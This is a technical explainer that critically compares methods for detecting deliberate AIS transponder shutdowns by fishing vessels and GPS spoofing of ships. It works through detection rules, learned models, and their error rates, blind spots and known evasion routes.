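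Multiplying the hourly chances assumes that reception in one hour is independent of reception in the next. That is doubtful, since satellites pass on a timetable and a faulty antenna stays faulty. If reception instead came and went in three-hour blocks, with a 0.3 chance of reception in each block, a 12-hour silence would require only four failures in a row, which has a probability of $0.7^4$, or 0.24. The chance that the silence was deliberate would then drop from 42% to 4%.

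### Four rules for a suspected shutdown

Global Fishing Watch applies four rules instead of calculating such probabilities. It records every gap of more than six hours and counts a gap as a suspected shutdown only if it meets all four. Its technical documentation sets out the rules in *Data Caveats* and *Gaps*.

| Rule | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| The gap lasts at least 12 hours | The number of satellites overhead varies a lot over shorter periods, and a typical AIS satellite needs about 12 hours to cover the same place again |
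| The gap starts at least 50 nautical miles from shore | Closer in, crowded water causes interference, and ships pass out of range of receivers on land |
| The gap starts where the map predicts more than 10 positions per day | Silence means little where satellites seldom hear anyone |
| Satellites received at least 14 positions from the ship in the 12 hours before the gap | The ship's transponder was working and satellites could hear it |

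If ten positions arrived independently over a day, the chance of receiving at least one in any given hour would be about 0.34, so the first case in the calculation is close to the worst reception that the third rule allows. The true hourly chance is probably lower, because real positions tend to arrive in bursts as a satellite passes. An hourly chance of 0.05 corresponds to little more than one position a day, far below the rule's minimum.

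The fourth rule is stricter than it looks, because 14 positions in 12 hours is a rate of 28 a day. In an area that averages 10 a day, a typical ship would provide only five in 12 hours, so most gaps that barely meet the third rule will fail the fourth.

The distance rule applies to where the gap starts, so it can flag a vessel that switches off 60 miles out and heads for the coast, but not one that switches off 40 miles out and heads for the high seas. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) shows why coastal gaps are hard to interpret, even with a receiver on land. The study used one receiver in Tokyo, whose coverage faded towards the mouth of the bay. A ship that disappeared from the data could have left the bay, entered a patch of poor reception, or switched off its transponder while moored, which some ships do although they should keep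 transmitting.

### How well the rules work

Welch and colleagues chose the fourth rule by testing different limits on labelled gaps, using data from a third satellite company, exactEarth. If a second source received a message during a gap, the ship was still transmitting. A gap in both sources is weaker evidence of a shutdown, since both companies' satellites can miss a ship's messages in the same crowded water.

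They compared the candidates by F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision $P$ than to recall $R$:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

The best version scored 0.739, with a precision of 0.86 and a false alarm rate of 3.72%. Solving the formula for $R$ gives a recall of about 0.47, so the rules missed roughly half of the deliberate shutdowns in the test. The researchers accepted this to keep false alarms down.

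The precision of 0.86 also depends on how many of the test gaps were deliberate. Together, the three figures imply that about a third were. If only 100 in 1,000 gaps were deliberate, the rules would flag about 47 of them and 33 technical gaps, and precision would fall to 0.59.

Later work suggests that technical gaps account for most hidden fishing activity in at least one region. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) attributed only 11 to 16% of this activity to deliberate switching off. These percentages can't be used directly in the precision calculation because they measure hours rather than numbers of gaps, and they include gaps too short or too near the coast for the rules to cover.

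Over the full three years of data, the rules identified 55,368 suspected shutdowns by vessels using 5,269 radio identities and sailing under 101 flags. More than 40% of the fishing vessels beyond 50 nautical miles had at least one. The shutdowns hid up to 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea, or more than 4.9 million hours. The estimate falls to 3.2% if at most two weeks of any one shutdown are counted.

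The true figure for deliberate silence could be higher than 6%, because the estimate leaves out shutdowns near the coast, shutdowns of less than 12 hours and those that the rules missed. It also leaves out vessels that never carried AIS. False alarms, however, inflate the estimate.

### Why the map of shutdowns partly shows reception

The rules can't detect a ship switching off its transponder in poorly covered water. Suppose 100 vessels switch off in each of two fishing grounds. Satellites hear ships well in the first and receive 8 positions a day in the second. With a recall of 0.47, the rules detect about 47 shutdowns in the first ground and none in the second. Welch and colleagues leave poorly covered areas off their maps, so a careful reader won't mistake a blank area for one without shutdowns. But the number of shutdowns counted for each flag state still depends on where its ships work.

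Reception also varies within the waters the maps include. The northwest Pacific and the waters off Argentina, West Africa and Alaska accounted for more than 40% of the hidden time. The fourth rule makes a shutdown easier to detect where satellites receive ships' signals more often, so comparing these areas by raw counts is risky.

A captain who knows the published rules can evade them by switching off the transponder for 11 hours at a time, or by waiting to do so until the ship is in poorly covered water. Sending false positions also leaves no gap to detect. The rules' 12-hour threshold is a long wait for a patrol, which is one reason to train a model that predicts when receivers should pick up each ship's signal.

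### Scoring each gap by its probability

Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*, had earlier tried something closer to the silence calculation. They estimated the hourly chance of hearing a ship from its location and the day, using a generalised additive model, a form of regression that fits smooth surfaces to data:

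$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=s(\text{longitude},\text{latitude})+f(\text{day})$$

The data were 2,000 vessel-days from more than 400 vessels in the Arafura Sea, between Australia, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, in September 2014. Because the surface $s$ is smooth, a cell with little traffic borrows information from its neighbours. The method needs no labelled shutdowns. It gives a gap of $L$ hours the score

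$$\text{PoG}=p(1-p)^L$$

and treats scores below 0.05 as high-risk. This score has a problem in poorly covered water. With $p=0.05$, even a one-hour gap scores 0.0475, so every gap there would count as high-risk. The formula gives the probability of a gap of exactly $L$ hours, and where gaps of many lengths are common, each single length is improbable. The chance of a gap at least that long, $(1-p)^L$, would be 0.95 for the same hour of silence.

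Ford and colleagues also divide each score by the vessel's own average, which partly corrects for transponders that are faulty or set to transmit once an hour. A ship with such a transponder has many improbable gaps, so one more is not unusual for it. The same correction could also hide a crew that habitually switches its transponder off.

To test the method, the researchers inserted artificial gaps of 1 to 18 hours into the records of a random third of the vessels. Those vessels rose by an average of 25 to 80 places in the risk ranking, depending on the length and frequency of the gaps. This confirms that the ranking responds to added gaps, but it doesn't establish why the top-ranked vessels had gaps in their records. Those vessels included tugs, pilot boats and military vessels, as well as several with known links to illegal fishing.

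Ford and colleagues say the main limitation is that the model can come to treat abnormal behaviour as normal. If every vessel in an area switches off its transponder, the model learns that silence is normal there. A reception map built from average messages per vessel may well have the same flaw, because ships that switch off for part of the day lower the average and make reception look poor.

### Where the ship could have been

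Both methods judge a silence by reception at or near the last known position, but a ship can travel a long way in 12 hours. Physics-guided gap detection, by Sharma and Shekhar (2024), in *Physics-Guided Abnormal Trajectory Gap Detection*, considers everywhere the ship could have gone. If it disappears at $A$ and reappears at $B$ after $T$ hours, and its top speed is $v$, it can have visited a point $X$ only if

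$$d(A,X)+d(X,B)\le vT$$

where $d$ is distance. These points fill an ellipse. The method divides the area into grid cells and marks a cell as covered if ships have sent enough reports from it in the past. The score is the share of cells in the ellipse that are covered, so a high score means that receivers should probably have heard the ship along most of its possible routes.

Sharma and Shekhar illustrate the benefit with a fishing vessel that switched off its transponder as it entered the Galápagos Marine Reserve and reappeared 15 days later. A straight line between the two positions crossed no covered cells and scored 0.0, while the ellipse scored 0.41. Two problems weaken the example. The paper's coordinates for the study area are in the North Atlantic, not around the Galápagos. Also, a ship at 10 knots can travel 3,600 nautical miles in 15 days, so the ellipse would be vast and its score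 would describe a whole region more than the ship's voyage.

The accuracy tests can't show whether the method distinguishes shutdowns from poor reception either. The researchers had no real labels, so they counted a gap in the Bering Sea as abnormal if their own score for it exceeded 0.6, then measured how accurately different methods found these gaps. Their score therefore helped define the right answers. With that cutoff, the Galápagos shutdown would have counted as normal.

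Sharma and Shekhar's coverage map also counts reports without dividing by the number of ships, so a stretch of ocean with little traffic can look uncovered even if satellites receive signals from every ship that crosses it. With ten years of data and the same limit, every cell counted as covered. The method isn't meant to handle sparse regions or faulty equipment, and they intend it as a filter for analysts, who would then check satellite images.

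*DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) describes software that combines gap detection with radar and optical images. A radar echo where no ship is reporting is evidence that doesn't depend on AIS reception. However, Global Fishing Watch warns in *Data Caveats* that the radar satellite Sentinel-1, which DarkVesselNet also uses, doesn't cover most of the open ocean and that its images miss most vessels under 15 metres. Radar is therefore most useful near the coast, where the four rules don't apply, and can do little to check the shutdowns they flag on the high seas.

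### Why ships go silent

Welch and colleagues used a second model, which plays no part in flagging gaps, to study why crews switch off transponders. It uses boosted regression trees, a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The researchers trained it to distinguish grid cells with at least one suspected shutdown from cells with fishing but no suspected shutdown. The inputs were eight possible drivers, including distance from shore, pirate attacks, and chlorophyll, which indicates rich fishing grounds. The model treats every flagged gap as a real shutdown, including any false alarms.

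Given one cell with a shutdown and one without, the trees rank the cell with the shutdown higher about 83% of the time. That figure may be too high because the researchers split the cells at random, as in the SWaT contamination test. Reception was also not one of the eight drivers, so a pattern it caused could appear to come from another driver.

Loitering by refrigerated cargo vessels, which can take on catch at sea, was the most important driver overall, accounting for 49% of the model's total importance. For longliners, distance from shore mattered most. Their shutdowns peaked around 200 nautical miles, where most countries' exclusive fishing zones end. Some of these vessels may have entered those zones to fish illegally. The *Oyang 77* stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it fishing inside.

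But many crews have lawful reasons to switch off their transponders. For trawlers, chlorophyll accounted for 50% of importance, which suggests that their crews were hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. For tuna purse seiners, piracy was the leading driver at 22%, and rules in some places explicitly allow crews to switch off AIS in dangerous waters. International rules exempt most fishing vessels from carrying AIS, and switching it off is generally not illegal in itself, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*.

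A vessel that disappears from AIS may remain visible to its own government through a separate vessel monitoring system (VMS), whose data competitors can't receive. US authorities, for example, use VMS to track the trawlers that caused the cluster off Alaska. Even a transfer of catch during a shutdown can be lawful. In one case, a fishing vessel's transponder went silent, but another on its fishing gear kept broadcasting and revealed a meeting with a cargo vessel. Both vessels had permission to transfer catch in the region.

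### How Global Fishing Watch uses the indicator in 2026

Global Fishing Watch's *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* describes a data set on the risk of illegal fishing, which now includes suspected shutdowns as one of its 11 indicators. For each year from 2017 to 2025, the data set counts each vessel's suspected shutdowns of more than 12 hours and of more than 24 hours. A separate indicator counts gaps of more than six hours that don't meet the rules. Other indicators include meetings at sea with blacklisted vessels and the length of voyages. Global Fishing Watch's *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* calls the data set experimental and says it maps risk without trying to determine guilt. Port authorities can use it to decide which vessels to inspect first.

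The four rules still apply, but the reception maps behind them date from 2017 to 2019, or 2020 at the latest. Satellite reception has improved considerably since then, so the third rule probably excludes some water where a silence would now suggest a switched-off transponder. Better reception also makes the fourth rule easier to meet and eliminates some technical gaps. Global Fishing Watch has also moved its AIS service to another supplier, Kpler, according to its *Platform and Data Updates*. A rise or fall in a fleet's count between 2017 and 2025 may therefore partly reflect changes in the receivers.

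Global Fishing Watch also publishes a coverage figure for each vessel, the percentage of hours at sea with at least one AIS message, and advises users to trust a vessel's activity record less when this figure is low. But a vessel heard in 150 of 200 hours at sea has a coverage of 75% whether satellites missed it for the other 50 hours or the crew turned the transponder off. To tell the difference, a user would have to compare the vessel with others in the same water at the same time.

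## A learned model that predicts when a ship should be heard

Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance*, tried to cut the 12-hour wait in Global Fishing Watch's rules to ten minutes. They trained a transformer on AIS messages from four Norwegian satellites, which collected about 4 billion messages worldwide in 2020. The model predicts whether another message from a ship should arrive within ten minutes. If it predicts a message and none comes, the system raises an alert.

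### Labels from the data themselves

No data set of confirmed shutdowns exists, so the researchers couldn't train a model to recognise them directly. They used self-supervised learning instead, in which the training labels come from the data:

1. Take a window of 25 successive messages from one ship.
2. Check whether the satellites received another message from that ship within ten minutes of the last one, and label the window "message" or "silence".
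3. Train the model to predict the label from the 25 messages.
4. In live use, wait ten minutes after a ship's latest message and compare the prediction with what happened.

If the last message in a window arrived at 14:02 and the next at 14:07, the label is "message". If the next one arrived at 14:40, the label is "silence", whatever the reason for the gap.

Bernabé and colleagues drew 500,000 windows from each month, split evenly between the two labels. They left out ships with fewer than 50 messages and silences that began within 5 km of a port, where crews may legally switch off their transponders. The table shows the results for 4.5 million windows.

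| Prediction | Next ten minutes | Verdict | Share of windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | Message | ordinary | 49.96% |
| Silence | Silence | ordinary | 49.80% |
| Silence | Message | model error | 0.04% |
| Message | Silence | alert | 0.20% |

### Inputs and baselines

For each message in the window, the model receives the ship's speed, the time of day, the time since the previous message, and how far the ship has moved north or south and east or west since that message. It takes the logarithm of the time gaps and distances so it can handle gaps of two seconds and two hours on one scale. It also receives the exact position of the latest message.

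The inputs don't include the satellites' positions, the weather or messages from other ships. The ship's position and the time of day probably make up for some of this, because each satellite passes over a given place at about the same local time every day. The recent gaps also show how well the satellites have been receiving this ship's messages.

In a comparison of designs, the full model classified 99.65% of windows correctly. A simple feed-forward network that received the same number of messages reached 96.82%, and a transformer without the special encoding of the inputs reached 90.86%. These baselines are all neural networks, and Bernabé and colleagues did not test a reception map or the silence score of Ford and colleagues on the same windows, so it is unclear how much a neural network improves on a simpler estimate of reception.

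Waiting times from 1 to 60 minutes gave similar accuracy, but the shortest left ten times as many silences to check as the longest. The researchers chose ten minutes after talking to maritime experts. The actual delay can be longer, because the satellites pass their data to a ground station on Svalbard, which can receive a message up to 96 minutes late.

### What the alerts are worth

The model raised 8,868 alerts, which is 0.4% of the 2.25 million silences it examined. That is only 24 a day for the whole world, but the windows are a sample. In the January sample, 5% of the intervals between messages lasted longer than about 67 minutes. If ten minutes of silence followed just 5% of the year's 4 billion messages, there would be about 200 million silences. At the same rate, they would produce about 800,000 alerts, or more than 2,000 a day. (Leaving out silences near ports would lower this figure.)

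Bernabé and colleagues stress that the reported accuracy is for predicting reception. It does not guarantee that the model detects shutdowns reliably. The 99.60% precision also describes reception, since it is the share of predicted messages that arrived. The share of alerts caused by a real shutdown is unknown.

In about 1,800 windows, the model predicted silence but a message arrived, which can only be a mistake. If it wrongly predicted a message equally often, about 7,000 of the alerts would have some other cause. But there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match, since interference can block a message that would otherwise have arrived as predicted.

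As a check, the researchers grouped similar alerts and looked for patterns. One group was around 50 fishing vessels that each disappeared 10 to 20 times during the year beside Argentina's exclusive economic zone, sometimes for days. They anchored at Montevideo before and after. A 2021 report by Oceana, a conservation group, had described the same behaviour there.

This shows that the model can flag a real pattern of suspicious silence. It doesn't measure the model's recall, because nobody counted how many of the vessels in Oceana's report the model missed. The example is also fairly easy, because silences that last for days would meet the 12-hour rule too. Rediscovering them doesn't show what the model gains by raising an alert after ten minutes.

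To measure recall, researchers would need a sensor that picks up ships whether or not they transmit. *Sea-Scan* (2026) describes one option, a fibre-optic cable on the seabed used as a long row of vibration sensors. The system detected 42 possible ship passages when no vessel was reporting by AIS. Recordings like these could be used to test a shutdown detector, but only near a cable, and the 42 passages are unconfirmed.

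### Shutdowns in the training data

The training data do not distinguish silences caused by a crew switching off its transponder from other silences. The model can therefore learn to treat frequent shutdowns as normal, a problem Ford and colleagues warned of in their own method.

The equal numbers of messages and silences in the training set make this more likely. In an invented example, silence follows 10% of all messages but 15% of those from one spot on the edge of a fishing zone, because crews switch off there. Nothing else in the inputs sets those windows apart. A model trained on the raw data would predict a message there, since one follows 85% of the time, and would flag every shutdown. Balancing the training set, however, requires keeping nine times as large a share of the silences as of the messages. The spot then contributes 135 silences for every 85 messages, so the model predicts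 silence and flags none of the shutdowns.

High accuracy therefore isn't always desirable. Every alert counts as an error in the accuracy figure, so a model with 100% accuracy would never raise one. A new version that scores higher may have learned more about satellite reception or about where crews usually switch off their transponders.

The problem seems not to have been severe in 2020, since the model flagged the Argentine vessels despite their repeated shutdowns. But 50 vessels that each go silent 10 to 20 times a year produce only about 40 to 80 shutdowns a month, and only some of these would enter a training set of 200,000 windows. The model might miss a larger fleet whose vessels went silent as often.

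A crew could also try to mislead the model by switching the transponder on and off for a while, so that reception looked patchy before the ship went silent for good. Bernabé and colleagues accept that they would struggle to detect illegal activity that closely imitates normal behaviour, but did not test any such evasion.

### A year of changing coverage

The number of messages collected each month in 2020 ranged from 80 million in December to 513 million in May. Ship traffic explains little of this difference, since the satellites received about 8,400 messages per ship in May and only about 2,000 in December. Bernabé and colleagues attribute the differences to technical problems on the satellites and say they noticed no effect on their results.

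Two tests measured how well the model stays accurate over time. In one, the model learned from each month's data and predicted the next month. In the other, it learned only from January, when the satellites collected 138 million messages. The table converts the reported accuracy figures into errors per 10,000 windows.

| Test month | Messages (millions) | Trained on previous month | Trained on January |
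| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 113 | 39 | 39 |
| March | 118 | 13 | 19 |
| April | 506 | 31 | 37 |
| May | 513 | 30 | 39 |
| June | 454 | 22 | 37 |
| July | 504 | 28 | 37 |
| August | 500 | 25 | 39 |
| September | 434 | 26 | 41 |
| October | 472 | 16 | 36 |
| November | 211 | 37 | 29 |
| December | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The January model never made more than 41 errors per 10,000, even when the satellites delivered almost four times as many messages as in its training month. The researchers conclude that frequent retraining is unnecessary. In October, though, the January model made more than twice as many errors as the retrained one. (The difference is 0.20 percentage points, while their text gives a maximum of 0.15.)

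The paper attributes the variation to the seasons, but message volume fits the figures at least as well. The January model lagged most from May to October, when volumes were far higher than in January. In November, when volume fell by more than half, the January model did better than the one trained on October. Season and volume changed together in 2020, so one year of data can't separate their effects.

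The test measures only part of how a change in coverage would affect alerts. Each monthly sample contains equal numbers of messages and silences, regardless of how common silences were that month. If worse reception doubled the number of silences, the number of alerts would double even at the same error rate. The monthly figures also combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how many of the January model's extra errors would have been alerts.

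An hour-long satellite failure could be worse than a month of poor reception, because many ships that the model predicted would be heard would go silent together, and the model would assess each one separately. An analyst could recognise such a failure by comparing neighbouring ships. Bernabé and colleagues propose adding the behaviour of nearby ships in future work.

Splitting the data by date put the same ships in both training and testing. In *Protocol before progress*, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) measured how much this matters for models that predict a ship's route. Sharing ships between training and testing lowered the one-hour prediction error by 23 to 25% for a model with over 7 million parameters, but by 2% or less for one with 0.43 million. The shutdown model has 0.47 million parameters, so the effect on it is probably small, although its task is different.

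### What happens to the gaps before training

A model can learn from a gap only if the gap is still in the data it receives. Suppose a fishing vessel reports at 12:00, switches off its transponder, and fishes in a closed area to the north. It reappears at 18:00, 30 nautical miles east of its last reported position.

| How the analyst prepares the track | What the model receives for the six hours |
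| --- | --- |
| Includes the time since the last message | one value, 21,600 seconds |
| Puts dummy values on a 10-minute grid | 35 markers for missing data |
| Interpolates on a 10-minute grid | 35 positions on a straight line, at a steady 5 knots |
| Cuts tracks at gaps of over an hour | two separate tracks, with no record of the gap |

Bernabé and colleagues use the first method. Singh and Heymann (2020), in *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data*, used dummy values on three days of data from a receiver at the port of Rostock. They divided each two-minute stretch into 60 slots and put a dummy value in every slot without a message. A moving ship may transmit only every ten seconds, so 48 of the 60 slots can be empty even when every message is received.

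Their network was about 99.9% accurate, but the task was much easier than it sounds. They labelled a stretch as an anomaly if it had at least 54 missing slots in a row after the first message. The network could therefore get the right answer by counting dummy values. All but 1,875 of the roughly 134,000 anomalies in its training data were artificial, made by deleting everything after a real message.

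Dummy values preserve the evidence of a gap but don't explain it. A second version was meant to separate deliberate shutdowns from lost reception. It counted a silence as lost reception if the ship was more than 40 nautical miles from the receiver, and it also received that distance as an input. The network learned this rule almost perfectly, but the rule would still count a deliberate shutdown 45 nautical miles out as lost reception.

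In *A Multi-task Deep Learning Architecture for Maritime Surveillance using AIS Data Streams*, Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent neural network on ship tracks with no gap longer than an hour. They filled in a position every ten minutes by assuming constant speed and course. The network learned how likely each movement is at each place, and the detector flagged tracks with too many unlikely movements.

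This is a reasonable way to find odd routes, and the one-hour limit keeps errors in the filled positions small. But as Bernabé and colleagues point out, a data set completed this way can't be used to detect shutdowns, because it contains artificial messages where real ones were missing. Nguyen and colleagues note that a vessel could evade an older method by switching off during a U-turn of about 30 minutes. In their own training data, interpolation would replace such a turn with a smooth path.

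Filling gaps more realistically can hide even more. *Data-Driven Trajectory Imputation for Vessel Mobility Analysis* (2026) describes a method that fills gaps using the routes of past traffic, so the result resembles a path a ship would really take. A detector that checks the completed track then finds normal behaviour because the analyst inserted it, which has the same effect as a concealment attack even though nobody forged anything.

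The artificial positions can also outnumber the real ones. *A Distributed Acoustic Sensing Dataset for Vessel Detection and Localization* (2026) interpolated 64,417 position reports to one per second, which produced more than 1.2 million positions, about 19 in 20 of them artificial. The researchers could not check the accuracy of these positions because they had no other record of where the ships were.

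An analyst who needs regular data can keep the evidence of a gap by marking every filled position and recording the gap's length. *VISTA* (2026) presents a gap-filling method that records where each repair came from. *Trustworthy Geospatial AI Workflows* (2026) argues more generally that reporting intervals and gaps should stay visible when researchers design and evaluate models.

### Ship-track models from 2025 and 2026

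Newer models often accept reports at irregular times, but researchers tend to remove long gaps from the data first. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats a ship's movement as a continuous curve, so reports can arrive at any moment. But its tracks from New York harbour end wherever a ship is silent for more than 30 minutes, and most intervals between reports last two to four minutes.

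*Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses the Norwegian satellite data from 2020 and includes the time between messages as an input. But the researchers removed tracks with extreme gaps or poor coverage, which probably also removed many long shutdowns. A single autoencoder flagged 292 tracks and a set of autoencoders for different vessel types and activities flagged 390, but the researchers had no confirmed anomalies to test which was right more often.

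Other models receive no direct information about time. *STCAD* (2026), an anomaly detector for very large collections of AIS data, represents each message by position, speed and course, and keeps only the order of the messages. A long silence may still show up as a jump in position, but if the ship returns to where its messages stopped before transmitting again, the model's input would contain almost no sign of the gap.

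In *MoCo-AIS*, Song, Soares and colleagues (2026) train a network to recognise similar routes. They cut tracks at gaps of more than an hour, interpolate to two-minute steps, and then delete some points at random or shift them slightly. The network learns to give two altered copies of one track nearly the same description. This helps it match routes despite poor reception, but a shutdown detector has to be sensitive to missing points because it uses them as evidence.

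Irregular timing also matters for predicting a ship's route. *A Multi-Modal Knowledge-Enhanced Framework for Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that interpolation can introduce large errors across long gaps. Its model uses a language model to help interpret irregular reports, and improved accuracy by 12 to 18% over earlier methods on two data sets. *WAY* (2025), which predicts destination ports, notes that merging reports from the same grid cell can reduce the bias from irregular intervals but loses detail.

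Tests on tracks with missing reports mostly measure errors in position. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had deleted about 110 minutes from each six-hour track in Danish waters, filled the gap with linear interpolation and with learned models, and measured how far the filled-in positions were, on average, from the true ones. The gaps were placed at random, so the ships behaved no differently during them. A crew that goes silent to make a detour is likely to stray much further from the filled-in path, and a model trained on ordinary traffic is unlikely to predict the detour.

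*Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) thinned Danish tracks, in one case to a quarter of their points, and measured how far they then differed from the originals. The anomaly detector ran before the thinning, so the test doesn't show how many anomalies it would have found in the thinned tracks.

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing how a gap affects a model's decisions. They deleted two hours from each of 1,800 tracks and tested how well several networks identified the type of ship. Their own model reached an F1 of 0.877, while a convolutional network that received interpolated positions reached 0.838. The networks differ in design, so interpolation may not explain the difference. The researchers also gave no scores for the complete tracks, so it is unclear how much the missing two hours reduced accuracy.

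## Detecting GPS spoofing from the reports of many ships

A ship that broadcasts false positions leaves no gap for a shutdown detector to find, and its track may look like an ordinary voyage. But counterfeit GPS signals usually affect nearby ships too, so an analyst can compare the ships' reports to find evidence that isn't in any single track.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) maps GPS spoofing worldwide using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. Its detector combines a motion model, fixed rules and a clustering algorithm. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand after studying the data, rather than having the detector learn them. It is therefore a useful baseline for learned detectors, whose training data someone could poison. To justify that risk, a learned detector should find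 spoofing that this one misses or raise fewer false alarms.

### Checking one ship's motion

The first stage examines each ship separately. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the ship's position $p$ and velocity $v$, and predicts the next position by assuming constant speed and course:

$$\hat{p}_{t+\Delta t}=p_t+v_t\,\Delta t$$

When the next report arrives, the filter moves its position estimate part of the way from the prediction to the reported position and adjusts its velocity estimate. Constant velocity is a fair assumption for a few minutes because a heavy ship is slow to speed up or turn.

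A report counts as anomalous if it fails any of three checks:

- The reported position is more than 5 km from the predicted one.
- The ship's speed is above 60 knots.
- The position is on land, with a buffer of 1 km along the coast.

The limits are deliberately loose. Harmless GPS and AIS errors can reach hundreds of metres, container ships are designed for about 19 to 25 knots, and even fast patrol craft rarely exceed 45.

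Suppose a ship is making 15 knots, or 0.46 km a minute, and its next report a minute later puts it 40 km away. The deviation is about 40 km and the implied speed about 1,300 knots, so the report fails two checks. An episode requires at least 70% of the points in a 30-minute window to be anomalous, which means 21 out of 30 if there is one a minute. It lasts until the ship has reported normally for 120 minutes in a row.

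Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 such episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes. At this point, an episode could still come from a faulty transponder, a crew falsifying its own position, or two ships using the same identity number.

### Looking for agreement between ships

The second stage draws a line for each episode from the ship's last normal position beforehand to its first normal position afterward. Where lines from different ships cross, the ships may have met the same interference. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then finds places with at least five crossings within 50 km. The researchers based this distance on the line-of-sight range between a transmitter on the ground and a ship's antenna, which they estimated at 26 to 64 km.

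Finally, the method discards ships whose episodes never overlap with another ship's, and merges clusters that recur. This left 31 zones, which the researchers graded by the strength of the evidence.

| Grade | Zones | Where | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corroborated | 13 | East Asian seas (6), Black Sea (4), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz | distinctive pattern and outside reports |
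| Newly identified | 9 | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | distinctive pattern only |
| Suggestive | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic | weaker pattern |

The first two grades make up the 22 zones with strong evidence of spoofing. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Off Gaza, the reported positions of many ships jumped to an airport in Jordan. Crews are unlikely to have coordinated these false positions, because the median zone contains ships from 30 flag states, and a median of 72% of the ships in a zone show the same pattern.

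Some of the 13 matches with documented incidents are loose. All six East Asian zones are matched to earlier spoofing around Shanghai and elsewhere in China, but one of the six is in the Gulf of Thailand. The evidence cited for the Strait of Hormuz includes interference during the 2026 Iran war, more than a year after the study's data end.

The Red Sea zone has the most precise match. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there after its reported track jumped onto a false straight line, and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. On 21 January, the reported track of the bulk carrier *Charmous* had jumped onto a similar line near Port Sudan. At least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times.

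The false tracks from January and May share a latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree, about a metre on the ground. Unrelated receiver faults are unlikely to produce such a match, so the same source was probably active about four months before the grounding (the paper gives five). The researchers found this in hindsight and published it over a year after the accident. The match shows that the data contained a warning, but not that a live monitor would have alerted the ship's bridge in time.

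### False alarms in busy ports

Nobody has a record of which ships were under GPS attack, so Raymaker and colleagues couldn't calculate recall or a false alarm rate. Instead, they measured the share of ships flagged in 22 busy ports without reported spoofing. The median was below 0.1%, and the highest was 0.8% in Hamburg, where several ships were sharing one identity number.

Dense traffic alone therefore doesn't set off the detector. But a low share of flagged ships can also mean that the rules miss much of the interference. Hong Kong is one of the 22 ports, and only 5 of its 5,900 ships were flagged, although the centre of a corroborated zone lies about 30 km from its container terminals. Either the interference barely affected the ships in port or the first stage missed it.

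The researchers also varied their settings one at a time and checked which zones remained. All 31 remained at deviation limits from 2 to 10 km, but only 17 remained when the required share of anomalous points was raised from 70% to 90%. This test compares each result with the published one, so it measures how stable the zones are. It doesn't confirm that spoofing caused them, because a persistent data fault could produce equally stable zones.

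### What thin coverage removes

The Kalman filter needs frequent reports because it restarts whenever two consecutive ones are more than seven minutes apart. Raymaker and colleagues note that over 92% of the intervals in their data are shorter than that. But this figure reveals little about remote waters, because a ship heard every ten seconds contributes 360 times as many intervals as a ship heard once an hour.

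After the filter restarts, it has no prediction to compare with the new report, so the 5 km check can't detect a jump that happened during the gap. The speed check also weakens, because a ship at the 60-knot limit could travel 111 km during an hour of silence, and any false position within that distance would pass it. Restarting the filter after three minutes instead of seven reduced the number of recovered zones from 31 to 22.

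Zones with few ships drop out most easily. In the tests of the first-stage settings, every zone that dropped out had 12 or fewer ships, except under the three-minute restart and the 90% rule. This is partly because a zone needs at least five crossings. If each of $n$ ships contributes one line, there can be at most $n(n-1)/2$ crossings, which is 66 for 12 ships, 15 for 6 ships, and only 3 for 3 ships. When receivers miss half the ships, the zone therefore loses about three quarters of its possible crossings.

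Coverage also limits who can check the results. Raymaker and colleagues reran their method on free data from the US agency NOAA and the Danish Maritime Authority, and reproduced two of the 31 zones, one in the Gulf of Mexico and one near Copenhagen. The public data were too sparse to reproduce the others. The researchers also warn that an empty stretch of the map does not prove that GPS was undisturbed there.

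### Slow drift and single ships

The method deliberately excludes displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, windows in which fewer than 70% of the points are anomalous, and anything that affects only one ship. The researchers therefore call their result a lower bound on spoofing, which holds if the zones they found are real.

A patient forger can stay within these limits and still shift a ship's reported position a long way. If the false position drifts from the true one by 0.5 km a minute, it is 30 km off after an hour. The drift adds at most 16 knots to the ship's apparent speed, so a ship making 14 knots would appear to make 30 at most.

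The filter doesn't help much either, because it follows the false reports. With the paper's noise settings and one report a minute, each report moves the filter's estimate about a quarter of the way from the predicted position to the reported one. The gap between prediction and report stops growing at about 2 km, where each correction equals the drift added since the last report. No check fails unless the false track runs onto land. The trend test for power grids had the same weakness.

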